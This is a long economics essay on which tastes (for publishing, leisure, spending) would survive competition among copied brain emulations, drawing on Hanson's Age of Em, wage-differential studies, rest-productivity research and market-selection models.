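Suppose that two equally good drafters will each take a job only if it makes an hour of life worth at least 0.03 more than the hour costs to run. The first is indifferent to drafting, so she asks for 0.03 an hour above running cost. The second gets enjoyment worth 0.03 an hour from drafting, so she asks only for running cost. In the crowded market, the employer keeps 0.02 from an hour of the first drafter's work and 0.05 from an hour of the second's, so he will order copies of the second even though both write identical contracts.

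In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith argued that the overall advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same neighbourhood tend towards equality. An unpleasant job has to pay more to attract the same people, and a pleasant one can pay less. Economists call the difference a compensating differential. The economist Heidi Williams opens her lecture notes on the subject, *Equalizing wage differentials* (2015), with Smith's passage.

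In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern asked biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre about the job offers they had received. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to publish, and whether they could continue their own research. His main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one.

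Stern needed to study people with several job offers because the most able scientists can often get both high pay and freedom to publish. Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce* that when Stern compared salaries across different people, jobs that were more open to science appeared to pay slightly more, although the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers made to the same person, those from science-oriented employers were lower, by about 20 per cent on Williams's reading of the main estimate. The pattern held when he left out the academic jobs. Accepted and rejected offers looked similar, which makes it less likely that the low salaries came from employers who were not serious about hiring.

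Stern's model shows what the discount measures. An employer that lets its scientists publish may also get better research from them, and a scientist can bargain for a share of the gain. Let *g* be her ability, *b* the output per unit of ability in an ordinary laboratory, *e* the extra output from openness to science, *s* the share of that extra output she can bargain for, and *t* the strength of her taste for science. Her wage in a science-oriented job is then

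wage = *g* × *b* + *g* × (*s* × *e* − *t*)

With *g* = 100, *b* = 1, *e* = 0.10, *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.25, she earns 80, compared with 100 at an ordinary laboratory. Without the taste she would earn 105. The measured discount therefore equals the value of the taste minus her share of any gain in output. If openness makes research more productive, the taste is worth more than the measured 20 per cent of salary.

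Williams also points out that the paper doesn't rule out a career motive, since young scientists may accept lower pay because publications will get them better jobs later. This motive and a liking for the work look the same in Stern's data, but they could have different effects among emulations. Hanson expects that most emulations would be temporary copies who do a short task and then end. Such a copy has no later career to invest in, though her line might, but she would still accept lower pay if she liked the work.

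In Stern's study, the employer had to provide something that scientists wanted, and may have lost money or secrets by doing so. Other tastes are satisfied by the work itself. A model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008), which Williams also describes, can be used to calculate how much an employer gains when a worker's interests match his own. Scientists who can choose their own approach accept a basic wage *R*. A firm that wants to choose for them must pay *R* + (1 − *m*) × *z*, where *m* is the probability that the scientist would have chosen the firm's approach anyway and *z* is how much she dislikes working on the other one. If *m* is 0.7 and *z* is 0.10, the firm pays 0.03 extra. If a scientist's curiosity always leads her to the approach the firm wants, *m* is 1 and the firm pays only *R*.

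### One template is enough

Tastes for publishing vary widely. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Their later survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), found that some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, while more than a third of those most likely to go into industry would give it up for free. Because the questions were hypothetical, the answers are weaker evidence than Stern's offers of what people would really accept, but they show how much preferences vary, which an average discount hides.

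The spread in how much researchers care about publishing matters much more when employers can copy workers. A company that needs 200 human researchers has to pay enough to attract the two-hundredth, who may care about publishing a great deal. A company that hires emulations needs to find only one suitable person. If it keeps its results secret, it will look for an able scientist who does not care about publishing and fill every post with her copies. A laboratory that publishes everything would instead copy someone who cares so much about publishing that she will work for almost nothing.

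Sauermann and Roach found that more able scientists cared more about publishing and wanted more money to give it up. In the 2014 survey, people who considered themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, were also more expensive to hire when publishing was allowed. A secretive company might therefore have to choose between a brilliant scientist who wants to publish and a slightly less brilliant one who does not mind. If it chose the first, a taste for open science would spread through the company even though it had no use for it.

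### How far can pay fall?

Enjoyment of the work can lower *d* to zero, but no further unless the emulation has savings and is willing to spend them on working. Once pay has fallen to running cost, a worker who would just accept the job costs the employer the same as one who would gladly do it for less. Competition over pay therefore eliminates workers who ask for more than the going rate but does not distinguish among those who would accept it.

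Commenters on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, disagree about how low copies' wages would fall. One imagines that owners auction off computing time and copies undercut one another until they earn only the cost of their hardware. In this scenario, the winners would be minds that would rather endure almost anything than stop existing. According to a reply, each line of copies pays to train and market its members and recovers the money from their wages, so the copies sign contracts that prevent them from working for bare subsistence. The first commenter then asks why a copy would keep to such a contract if the alternative was death.

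The need to pay for training is a good reason why the price of work would stay above running cost, as the reply argues, but it does not show that the copies would receive the difference. A line could collect 0.04 an hour for training and still give its copies nothing beyond their hardware. If those copies enjoyed their work, the line could charge less for it than a line whose copies wanted another 0.03 for themselves.

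Tastes unrelated to work also affect the pay that someone will accept. A lawyer who finds life worth living because she can remember a few hundred pieces of choral music needs very little money. One who needs a large simulated estate to be content will ask for more or refuse to let anyone copy her. Neither taste changes the contracts they write. Competition over pay therefore favours private tastes that are cheap to satisfy, but it does not favour one equally cheap taste over another.

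### Agreeing to copies, and to endings

An emulation may also refuse to be copied at any wage, because she thinks there should be only one of her or because her religion forbids copying. Hanson expects traditional religions to survive among emulations, but thinks they would have to clarify their doctrines about death and the sins of copies. Suppose two lines each have 1,000 members and earn the same profit per hour, but the first refuses to grow beyond 1,000. If the second doubles every month, it will have about four million members after a year, so the refusal alone determines which line fills the market.

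Attitudes to ending may matter even more. Hanson describes short-lived copies called spurs, which start at the beginning of the working day, do a task that might take an hour, and then end or retire. He estimates that using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the spur's experience of the task is lost. In the example, the running cost would fall from 0.95 to between about 0.32 and 0.48, and the margin would rise from 0.05 to more than 0.50. The garden's 2 per cent cost is trivial by comparison. Once rivals used spurs, the price of an hour's work would fall, and a line that refused to make them would have to be far better at its job to stay in business.

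The two lines differ in a belief about personal survival. Hanson thinks emulations would come to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they choose not to remember. An emulation who saw it as death could be just as good a lawyer, but employers could hire her only for longer, more expensive stretches.

This conflicts with the prediction in the comment thread that the survivors would be minds who would endure anything rather than stop existing. Such a mind would accept very low pay, but it would make a poor spur and might try to escape before the task was over. If spurs save as much as Hanson thinks, competition would favour people who care a great deal about their line surviving and very little about whether any one copy does. The commenter doubts that people would be loyal enough to a group to die for it, but employers would only need to find a few able templates who were.

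Attachments to other people could also limit copying. If a lawyer refuses to be copied unless her husband is copied too, and he has no work, each copy of her would cost twice as much to run. If he is an equally productive accountant on the same project, the attachment adds no cost. Hanson expects employers to usually copy whole teams, which would favor people whose closest friends are their colleagues.

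### When others can see the taste

A taste that changes neither a worker's contracts nor her costs may still affect her prospects if other people know about it. Emulations would have less privacy than human workers do. Hanson expects them to record their lives and to agree to be placed sometimes in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An employer could use these to find out what a lawyer does when she thinks nobody is checking. Emulations might also be able to read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states.

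He also describes a more limited kind of inspection. Two spurs, one from each side of a negotiation, enter a sealed environment he calls a safe, and only a single yes or no comes out. An employer could use a safe to learn whether a candidate enjoyed drafting without learning anything else about her.

An employer would want to know whether a drafter enjoys her work, because the answer tells him how little he can offer. Suppose the going rate is 0.03 above running cost, and a drafter who enjoys her work would accept running cost alone. If employers cannot see this, she earns 0.03 that she does not need, and her line can save it or spend it on more copies. If they can, they will offer her running cost and keep the 0.03. She then gets more orders than her rival because she is more profitable to hire, but each of her copies is poorer. Enjoying the work could therefore go with faster growth in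 wealth when employers cannot inspect minds, and with faster growth in numbers when they can.

A taste can also be a clue to how well someone works. If the choral singers among known templates have turned out to be careful workers, an employer may give a newly scanned singer a first order for that reason. The clue would no longer matter once she had her own record, but the first few orders might decide whether she ever got one. A careless singer could benefit from the reputation of other singers, and a careful person with an unpopular taste could be harmed by the reputation of others who share it.

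Some employers would dislike a worker's taste even if it didn't affect her output. An employer who refuses to hire choral singers loses 0.02 an hour if the singer he turns away would have earned him 0.05 and her replacement earns him 0.03. If the two are equally profitable, his dislike costs him nothing, so competition among employers gives him no reason to drop it. Among workers of equal ability, the tastes of whoever orders the copies could therefore decide which private tastes spread.

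Customers can affect the price as well as the number of orders. A religious school might pay more for a teacher who shares its faith, even if an unbeliever would teach the same lessons. Human schools have to rely on what applicants say about their faith, but a school that could inspect minds could check. A sincere believer would then be worth more than someone who only behaved like one, so private conviction would affect *p* without changing the lessons.

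Governments could act on private tastes, for example by forbidding anyone to copy a person who enjoys cruelty. Hanson thinks regulating copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. But he also expects police to use spurs that examine private information and report only violations of the law, and a government could use such spurs to enforce rules about tastes. It could also forbid employers to examine workers' tastes, and workers would then have less reason to spend attention hiding them. Hanson expects team members to let one another read their minds and to manage their expressions in front of outsiders. A lawyer who managed her expressions all day to hide her love of choral music might lose more output by hiding it than she would by loving the music openly.

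## Are preferences for leisure priced out?

A lawyer can love choral music without spending any working time on it, but when she takes an evening off, her hardware runs while nobody pays for her work. Still, wanting evenings off may add no cost if she never takes them. Two lawyers who work every hour their employer asks for produce the same contracts at the same cost, even if one would much rather be at home.

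### What an hour off costs

Let *r* be the share of her running time that a worker spends not working, *y* the value of what she produces in an hour of work, and *c* her running cost. For each hour that she runs, her employer makes

profit = (1 − *r*) × *y* − *c*

In the crowded market of the earlier examples, *y* is 1.00 and *c* is 0.95. A worker who rests 10 per cent of the time brings in 0.90 an hour and loses 0.05, while a rival who never rests earns 0.05. If rest makes her sharper, she breaks even once her output per working hour rises by 5.6 per cent. To match her rival, it must rise by 11.1 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.111 is 1.

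The 11.1 per cent figure does not depend on the running cost, because both workers pay it. A lower running cost only makes it easier to survive while earning less than a rival.

| Running cost | Profit if she never rests | Profit if she rests 10% of the time | Most rest she can take without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 75% |

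The worker who rests can still cover a running cost of 0.80. But if each line spends all its income on running more copies, hers shrinks by 10 per cent relative to her rival's in every round. By the time her rival's line has doubled, hers is 72 per cent as large.

How much leisure an emulation could afford therefore depends heavily on how far its wages exceed its running cost. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The Age of Em* asks whether Hanson means wages 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. A commenter, apparently Hanson, guesses in reply that 10 per cent is typical. If subsistence means running cost, a worker paid 50 per cent above it could rest a third of the time, one paid 10 per cent above it about an eleventh, and one paid 1 per cent above it hardly at all.

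Pausing an emulation is much cheaper than letting her rest. Rent is about half of the running cost on efficient hardware, so a paused worker whose hardware stands idle would cost about 0.475 an hour. If she is paused 10 per cent of the time, she loses only 0.0025 an hour on average, and if someone else rents the hardware during the pause, she loses nothing. But a paused emulation experiences nothing, and she resumes exactly as tired as when she stopped.

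Running an emulation slowly does not make her leisure cheaper either. Hanson expects the cost of running her to be roughly proportional to her speed, so an evening at a tenth of normal speed costs a tenth as much per hour of real time but lasts ten times as long. He expects emulations usually to run faster during leisure than during work, which would return her to work sooner at about the same cost.

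Leisure would cost a lawyer less if she could put it off until retirement. Suppose she works at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, and retires to human speed, where she costs a thousandth as much to run. If her savings doubled every month along with the economy, she could retire on about as much money as it takes to run her at working speed for one hour on the clock. She experiences that hour as a thousand hours, so if she set aside 1 per cent of her running cost, she could save enough in about eleven subjective years. But Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two on the clock, and at human speed she would experience no more than that, so she might get a year of leisure after decades of work.

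### How much rest does Hanson expect?

Hanson's figure of perhaps twelve working hours per subjective day comes to 84 hours in a seven-day week or 72 in a six-day one. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between about 1820 and 1850.

An emulation who sleeps eight hours a day and works twelve has four hours off, a quarter of her waking time. In the crowded market she would bring in 0.75 per waking hour and cost 0.95, so Hanson's working day is impossible there unless the time off makes her more productive or her work sells for more. Her work would sell for more if everyone had to rest for the same amount of time, because no one would then fall behind the others by resting, as in Alchian's race when all the competitors share a handicap.

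Scott Alexander doubted that the time off would last. In his review of the book, he predicted that engineers would soon suppress emulations' sexual desire, and that this, combined with stimulants, would produce workers who wanted to think only about their task. Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* that workers who take breaks get more done, and that the gain does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Mind-wandering takes time from the current task but helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help people build them.

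These are reasons to expect rest that raises productivity enough to make up for the time it takes. A reader commenting on the same post asks why emulations would have any leisure in the sense of time to work on whatever they like, whether or not anyone will buy the result. Hanson's productivity argument gives no reason to expect that kind of leisure. If breaks improve work, the employer will provide them only until they stop improving it, even if the worker would enjoy more.

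Hanson has also looked for clues about which pastimes people give up first. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he uses a 2010 government survey to compare how Americans spent weekdays and weekends. On weekdays they slept 8.4 hours, compared with 9.3 at weekends, and spent nearly as much time eating as they did at weekends. But they spent half as much time socialising and less than a third as much on religion. Arts and entertainment fell from 0.15 hours at weekends to 0.05 on weekdays, while television fell only from 3.2 hours to 2.5.

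The comparison is a weak guide to what overworked people would do, because services and concerts mostly take place at weekends. Still, if long hours cut into leisure in the same pattern, people would spend their remaining time mainly on sleep and meals, which restore them for work. They would give up art and friendship early, and those are the losses Bostrom fears in his world of all work and no fun.

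### Would employers copy the most robot-like people?

In his Econlib review, Bryan Caplan asks why employers would not just copy "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's detail about how emulations live would be the opposite of the truth. In a later Econlib post, he calls it silly to discuss emulations' love lives and religion. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he expects emulations to be slaves and argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

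Hanson replies that working hours and submission to bosses have varied a great deal in the past, and that people who worked 70 hours a week in the nineteenth century were still recognisably like us. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he and Caplan agree that competition would favour whoever is most productive per subjective minute. He therefore treats the most productive people alive today as the best evidence, and says those he knows are nothing like robots. He read widely on worker productivity while writing the book and found no claim that robot-like people do best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations or the names of such workers.

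The disagreement has a large effect on how much of the book Caplan judges wrong. He checked 23 quotations from it and judged about 80 per cent of them wrong. Hanson counts 63 per cent from Caplan's own remarks, and says the figure would be 31 per cent without the disagreements that rest on emulations being robot-like.

Caplan's phrase combines docility with indifference to leisure, but a person can have either trait without the other. A quarrelsome surgeon, for example, may work ninety hours a week. Hanson's evidence is strongest against the claim that emulations would be docile, since it is hard to think of a great scientist or trial lawyer who only does as she is told. His evidence on leisure is weaker, and he accepts that emulations would be workaholics.

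Hanson's evidence also comes from a world where nobody can copy the best workers. A firm that needs a brilliant lawyer today accepts her long holidays because it cannot find anyone equally brilliant who does not want them. Suppose one in a hundred lawyers of her ability is indifferent to time off. A firm choosing among ten such lawyers has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one, but a firm choosing among a thousand would expect to find ten. He could still be right if the curiosity that makes someone brilliant also gives her interests outside work, because then an equally able lawyer who is indifferent to time off might not exist. To test this, an employer would have to compare equally able people who differ in how much they want to be elsewhere, because the productivity of today's most able people is not enough evidence.

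### Does rest pay for itself?

If rest raised output enough, even an employer who cared only about profit would insist on it. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) used records of British munition workers during the First World War, most of them women, to study how output changed with hours. Output was proportional to hours up to a certain number of hours a week, then kept rising but more and more slowly. The weeks ran from 60 to 100 hours, according to *You really can work longer hours without killing your productivity* (Kohli), and by 1916 even the British government thought them excessive.

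An employer who pays by the hour should worry about a curve like this, but an employer of emulations may not need to. Suppose each of the first 50 hours in a week produces 1.00 and each later hour produces 0.50. An employer who pays a human 0.95 an hour loses 0.45 on each hour after the fiftieth. An emulation who is awake for 112 hours a week costs 0.95 for each of those hours, whether she works or not, so 20 more hours of work bring in another 10.00 at no extra cost. While she is running anyway, her employer gains by working her until an extra hour adds nothing or reduces what she can do later.

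Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, hypothesized that a long week leaves too little time to recover, so the following week's work suffers. To test this, he compared each week's output with the hours worked in the weeks before and after. Both papers use observations from wartime factories, where hours were not assigned at random, and filling shells is very different work from drafting contracts.

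Alexandra Schubert and Jenny Wang did assign rest at random. In *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest* (2025), they hired 832 lower-income South Africans for an online task that demands constant attention and quickly tires people. The work came in five ten-minute segments. After the second, the workers said whether they would rather work or take a break during the third, and the researchers then randomly assigned 95 per cent of them to one or the other. Those on a break listened to a recording designed to help them rest. In the last two segments they earned 23 per cent more than those who had worked straight through, which made up for the earnings they had missed during the break.

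Rested workers made up their lost earnings here partly because the later segments paid more. If every segment had paid the same and earnings are a fair measure of output, the rested workers would have produced 2 × 1.23 = 2.46 segments' worth of work after the second segment, compared with about 3 for the others. At a gain of 0.23 per segment, the benefit would have to last for more than four segments, or about 43 minutes of work, to make up for the lost one. It might have lasted that long, but the experiment ended after twenty minutes of work.

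Only 19 per cent of the workers chose the break. Those who turned it down would have earned about 8 per cent more with it, counting a small payment for listening to the recording, although this estimate is only marginally significant. People with a strong work ethic were less likely to choose rest. An emulation who never wants to stop may therefore be less productive than one who does. But an employer could schedule the breaks, and then both would rest equally often.

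The largest study of longer time off, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations first reorganised their work to make it more efficient, then cut the week to four days for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health than before the trial. Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being* quotes the finding that 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

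The organisations in the trial were not randomly selected. HealthDay (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledged these companies were already interested in a shorter week and may have cared more about their employees' well-being from the start. An earlier version of the study, *Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2023), thanks campaigners for the four-day week as partners. The employees also knew the trial's purpose, and the measures relied on self-reports.

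An emulation's employer mainly needs to know whether four days produced as much as five, which requires 25 per cent more output per day. The gains in well-being do not show this. Wen Fan told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that the team had wondered whether people would rush to get the same work done and feel worse, but stress fell. If better mood raises output as much as the larger BT estimate suggests, happiness would have to rise by about two points out of ten to make up for the lost day. And if the work became more efficient because it was reorganised, a ruthless employer could reorganise it and keep the fifth day.

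### One evening off for a hundred workers

Human workers have to do their own resting, but an emulation can start work fresh because another copy rested. Suppose an emulated lawyer rests for an hour and then makes ten spurs that each work for an hour. All ten start fresh, and only one hour in eleven is spent on rest. With a hundred spurs, it is one hour in 101, which a 1 per cent increase in output would offset. This is consistent with Hanson's estimate that spurs save a factor of two or three, since a worker who works twelve hours a day runs for two hours for every hour of work.

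Each spur would remember having just had time off, even though the break happened only once. The memory would be as vivid for the hundredth spur as for the first, so a line could keep a taste for free evenings and, in a sense, satisfy it with very little actual leisure. But the line would still spend most of its running time working.

When a spur ends, what it learned is lost. Replying to a reader of Caplan's review, Hanson pointed out that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer who has to remember a client for years cannot start each morning from the same rested copy, so she needs rest herself. Leisure would probably survive best in jobs like hers, where it also improves the work.

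### Screening for a hidden taste

An employer who wants workers with little interest in leisure has to identify them, and applicants have a reason to pretend to be among them. In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described how this can drive people to work longer hours than anyone would otherwise want, a result he called the rat race.

Suppose a law firm promotes lawyers to posts where nobody supervises them. A lawyer who likes working is worth 100 to the firm in such a post, and one who would rather be at home is worth 60. Under supervision they do equally good work, so the firm cannot tell them apart. If there are equal numbers of each, it can pay everyone 80.

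Now suppose that each extra weekly hour is as unpleasant as losing 1 in pay for the keen lawyer, and as losing 3 for the other. A rival firm offers 100 to anyone who works 14 extra hours and 60 to anyone who doesn't. The keen lawyer takes the long hours, since 100 − 14 leaves her with 86, which is better than 80. The other accepts 60, since the long hours would leave her with 100 − 42 = 58. Even if the extra hours produce nothing, they separate the two lawyers. If the firm could see who liked working, the keen lawyer would get her 100 without working the extra hours.

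Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor argued in 1996 that large law firms use junior lawyers' hours in this way when deciding whom to make a partner, and that the lawyers therefore work longer than they would like. Law firms are a likely place for a rat race because partners share the firm's income, so each has reason to worry about a colleague who will coast.

A firm would have to test each emulation template only once. In a post on Econlib (2016), Caplan suggests creating a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and then demanding the same performance from every other copy. That would measure how hard a person can work when terrified, and someone who loves leisure might do as well as anyone. To find out how hard she works unsupervised, the firm would have to watch her when she thought she was alone, perhaps in one of the simulations that Hanson expects emulations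 to agree to. But he also expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and to be especially loyal as a result. An emulation who could never rule out a test might never slack, even if she wanted to.

Either way, the firm would no longer need the 14 extra hours. Long hours worked only to prove keenness should therefore become rarer among emulations than among human lawyers, at least for templates with a known record. The lawyer who would rather be at home is worse off if the tests show that she slacks when unobserved, but if they show that she doesn't, her preference gives the firm no reason to turn her down.

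### The wish that remains

Suppose an emulated lawyer works for herself and earns 1.00 an hour. If she values an hour off at 1.20, she takes it, and her line falls behind unless the rest makes up for the lost earnings. If she values it at 0.60, she works, just like a colleague who values it at nothing. Competition then removes the stronger preference but does not select between the two weaker ones, much as it did not select between small degrees of concern for others in the prisoner's dilemma.

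However, the first free hour of a week is usually worth far more than the tenth, and few people would give up the first for any ordinary wage. Most of those who never rest would be unusual or have no choice. If productive work requires a few hours of rest a day, many more people could pass market selection, because the employer would supply the free hours they want most and they would need to give up only the others.

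Selection can still act on a desire for more time off than that if the desire has side effects. A lawyer who resents her hours may ask for higher pay. She may also need supervision, which would take a fifth of the employer's margin in the crowded market if it cost 0.01 an hour. If losing her evenings makes her gloomy, she may negotiate badly. Competition would favour people who could stay cheerful without the evenings off they wanted.

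A wish for leisure that does not affect output could persist through any number of copies, though whether a wish that is never satisfied counts as a surviving value is a separate question. The wish could still disappear for reasons unrelated to competition. A lawyer who longed for free evenings and never had them might ask an engineer to remove the longing because it hurt, even if that did not improve her work. In the Price equation, that loss would appear as a change within her line, and the selection term would be zero.

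## Does it matter to competition what wealth is finally spent on?

An emulation whose wage barely covers her running cost can buy very little, whatever her tastes. If wages fall that far, most other income goes to whoever owns the hardware, the scans and the firms that order copies. These owners could pay for choirs, gardens and free evenings that no worker could afford. But owners compete too, because some fortunes grow faster than others. If the fortunes of owners who love choral music kept growing more slowly than the rest, choirs would get a shrinking share of what the economy produces.

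### Two clans

Suppose two groups of owners, or clans, start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. A clan might be a family, a charitable fund or a line of emulations that pools its earnings. The singers spend 1 per cent of their wealth on choirs each period and reinvest the other 99 per cent. The builders spend 2 per cent on monuments and reinvest 98 per cent. If one unit of invested wealth is worth *R* a period later, the singers' wealth grows by a factor of 0.99 × *R* each period and the builders' by 0.98 × *R*. After *t* periods,

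singers' wealth / builders' wealth = (0.99 / 0.98)ᵗ

The singers are about 2.8 times as rich as the builders after 100 periods and about 160 times as rich after 500. Both clans earn the same return, so it does not affect these ratios. Neither does what they buy. The ratios would be the same if the singers put up monuments and the builders hired choirs, or if both clans burned the money. The singers also end up spending more, because after 69 periods they are more than twice as rich as the builders, and 1 per cent of their wealth is more than 2 per cent of the builders'.

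At a return of 10 per cent a period, the builders' share of total wealth falls even though their wealth grows by 7.8 per cent. At a return of 1 per cent, their wealth shrinks by about 1 per cent each period.

If the clans spend these percentages every month, the singers will take nearly 42 years to become 160 times as rich as the builders. If the era of emulations lasts only two years, as Hanson thinks it may, they will end it only about 28 per cent richer. The worker with the simulated garden fell 23 per cent behind in the time it took her rival's line to double. In such an economy, a small increase in labour costs would matter much sooner than a small luxury that an owner buys out of profits.

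The example assumes that a clan's purchases do not affect its return. But a choir that improves the morale of the clan's lawyers is partly an investment, so its net cost is less than what the clan pays the singers. A hobby that distracts the people who manage the clan's money costs more than its price because it also lowers the clan's return.

### The most patient household

Clans may save different shares because some are more patient than others. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if households differ in patience, the most patient will end up with all the wealth and the rest will live at subsistence level. Becker studied this idea in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), using a model where households earn wages, own capital and cannot borrow.

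Suppose the singers are willing to postpone spending if their savings earn at least 2 per cent a period, while the builders want at least 3 per cent. As long as capital earns more than 2 per cent, the singers go on saving, and the growing stock of capital pushes the return down. Once the return reaches 2 per cent, the singers keep their wealth constant. The builders are now earning less than they want, so they spend a little of their capital each period until they have none. In the resulting steady state, the singers own all the capital and the builders live on their wages. The same would happen if the builders wanted 2.01 per cent, although it would take longer.

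Human builders might live comfortably on their wages, but emulations who earn barely more than their running cost would have to stop building monuments. However, Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that such an economy can also move in a two-period cycle, and the impatient households do not fall to subsistence on every path.

### Investing well

The two clans earned the same return by assumption, but real investors differ in how well they predict the future. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who differ in patience, beliefs and how much satisfaction they get from consuming more. If traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive, meaning that their consumption does not dwindle to nothing.

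*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates this with an economy that has two possible states, a boom and a slump. Traders can buy one contract that pays in a boom and another that pays in a slump. Each trader has a discount factor β, the weight she gives to satisfaction next period compared with satisfaction now. In this example she reinvests the fraction β of her wealth each period and divides it between the contracts according to how likely she thinks each state is. The price of each contract is then the average probability that traders give to the state in which it pays, with richer traders counting for more.

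Suppose a boom comes 60 per cent of the time. The builders know this, but the singers think the chance is 50 per cent, and for now both clans reinvest the same share of their wealth. If they are equally rich, a contract that pays 1 in a boom costs 0.55 and one that pays 1 in a slump costs 0.45. For each unit invested, the builders get about 1.09 in a boom and 0.89 in a slump, while the singers get 0.91 and 1.11. Each boom raises the builders' wealth relative to the singers' by 20 per cent, and each slump lowers it by 20 per cent. After 60 booms and 40 slumps, the builders are about 7.5 times as rich as the singers. The singers still have about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 periods.

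Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = log β − *I*

Here *I* measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If the true chance of a boom is *p* and the trader believes it is *b*,

*I* = *p* × log(*p* / *b*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*))

This is zero when *b* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is lower than another's eventually vanishes. The table shows the index for several clans when the true chance of a boom is 60 per cent.

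| Share of wealth reinvested | Believed chance of a boom | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | −0.010 |
| 98% | 60% | −0.020 |
| 99% | 53% | −0.020 |
| 99% | 50% | −0.030 |

Believing the chance is 53 per cent is about as bad for a clan as spending an extra 1 per cent of its wealth each period. If the singers reinvest 99 per cent of their wealth but believe the chance is 50 per cent, the builders can keep spending 2 per cent of theirs on monuments and still end up with almost all the wealth.

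Nothing else about the traders enters the index. Blume and Easley say that payoff functions, which give a trader's satisfaction from each level of consumption, do not affect survival, provided that a trader with almost nothing would give up nearly anything for a little more. Their model has only one consumption good, so it does not include choirs or monuments. But in such an economy, a clan's liking for either could affect its survival only by changing how much it saved or how it invested.

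As with Alchian's firms, motives do not matter. A clan that reinvests 99 per cent because its founder's will requires it does as well as one that reinvests as much out of patience. Owners who act in their own interest may even do worse. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that Blume and Easley describe, firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay will almost certainly fail in the end, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

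The result depends on traders being able to insure against everything. Blume and Easley give an example in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs then find saving less attractive, so they spend more now, and in the long run the optimists drive them out. An emulation economy might well have gaps in insurance too. A line that depends on orders for its copies might be unable to insure against its template going out of fashion. How its members feel about risk would then affect how much they saved and whether the line survived.

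### When the economy keeps growing

Blume and Easley's result also assumes that total output stays within fixed limits, which it would not do in an economy that doubles every month. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) examines a growing economy whose investors disagree about its average growth rate. Survival there depends on patience, accuracy and relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If a clan doubles its spending, the value of one more unit falls by half when its relative risk aversion, γ, is 1, and to a quarter when γ is 2.

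The term suggests an attitude to gambling, but Blume and Easley point out that the same effect appears in an economy with no risk at all. A clan that expects to be much richer next year has less reason to save for it, and a high γ makes that reason weaker still. In the standard model of saving,

growth rate of spending = (interest rate − rate of impatience) / γ

Suppose the economy doubles every month. The singers have a γ of 1 and own nearly everything, so their spending doubles every month too. The builders are equally patient and accurate, but their γ is 2, so their spending doubles only every two months. After a year the economy is 4,096 times as large and the builders are 64 times as rich, so their share of the world's wealth has fallen to 1/64 of what it was.

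In a growing economy, a clan's goals can affect its survival because some goals are satisfied sooner than others. A clan that wants one excellent choir has little use for a second and none for a thousandth. A clan that wants as many people as possible to hear good choral music may value the thousandth choir almost as much as the first, so it has more reason to put off spending and grow. Competition would favour the second goal, although both are about choral music. A clan that wanted one excellent monument would do as badly as the clan that wanted one excellent choir.

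Blume and Easley's index for a growing economy has an extra term, (1 − γ) × *g*, where *g* is the growth rate. In an economy that doubles every month, this term lets small differences in γ outweigh large errors in belief. If the accurate builders have a γ of 1.03 and the singers a γ of 1, the singers win even though they think a boom is 50 per cent likely when it is 60 per cent likely. Yan found that an investor with badly wrong beliefs can come to dominate the market even if preferences differ only slightly. When all investors had the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lost out, but with realistic figures the process was extremely slow.

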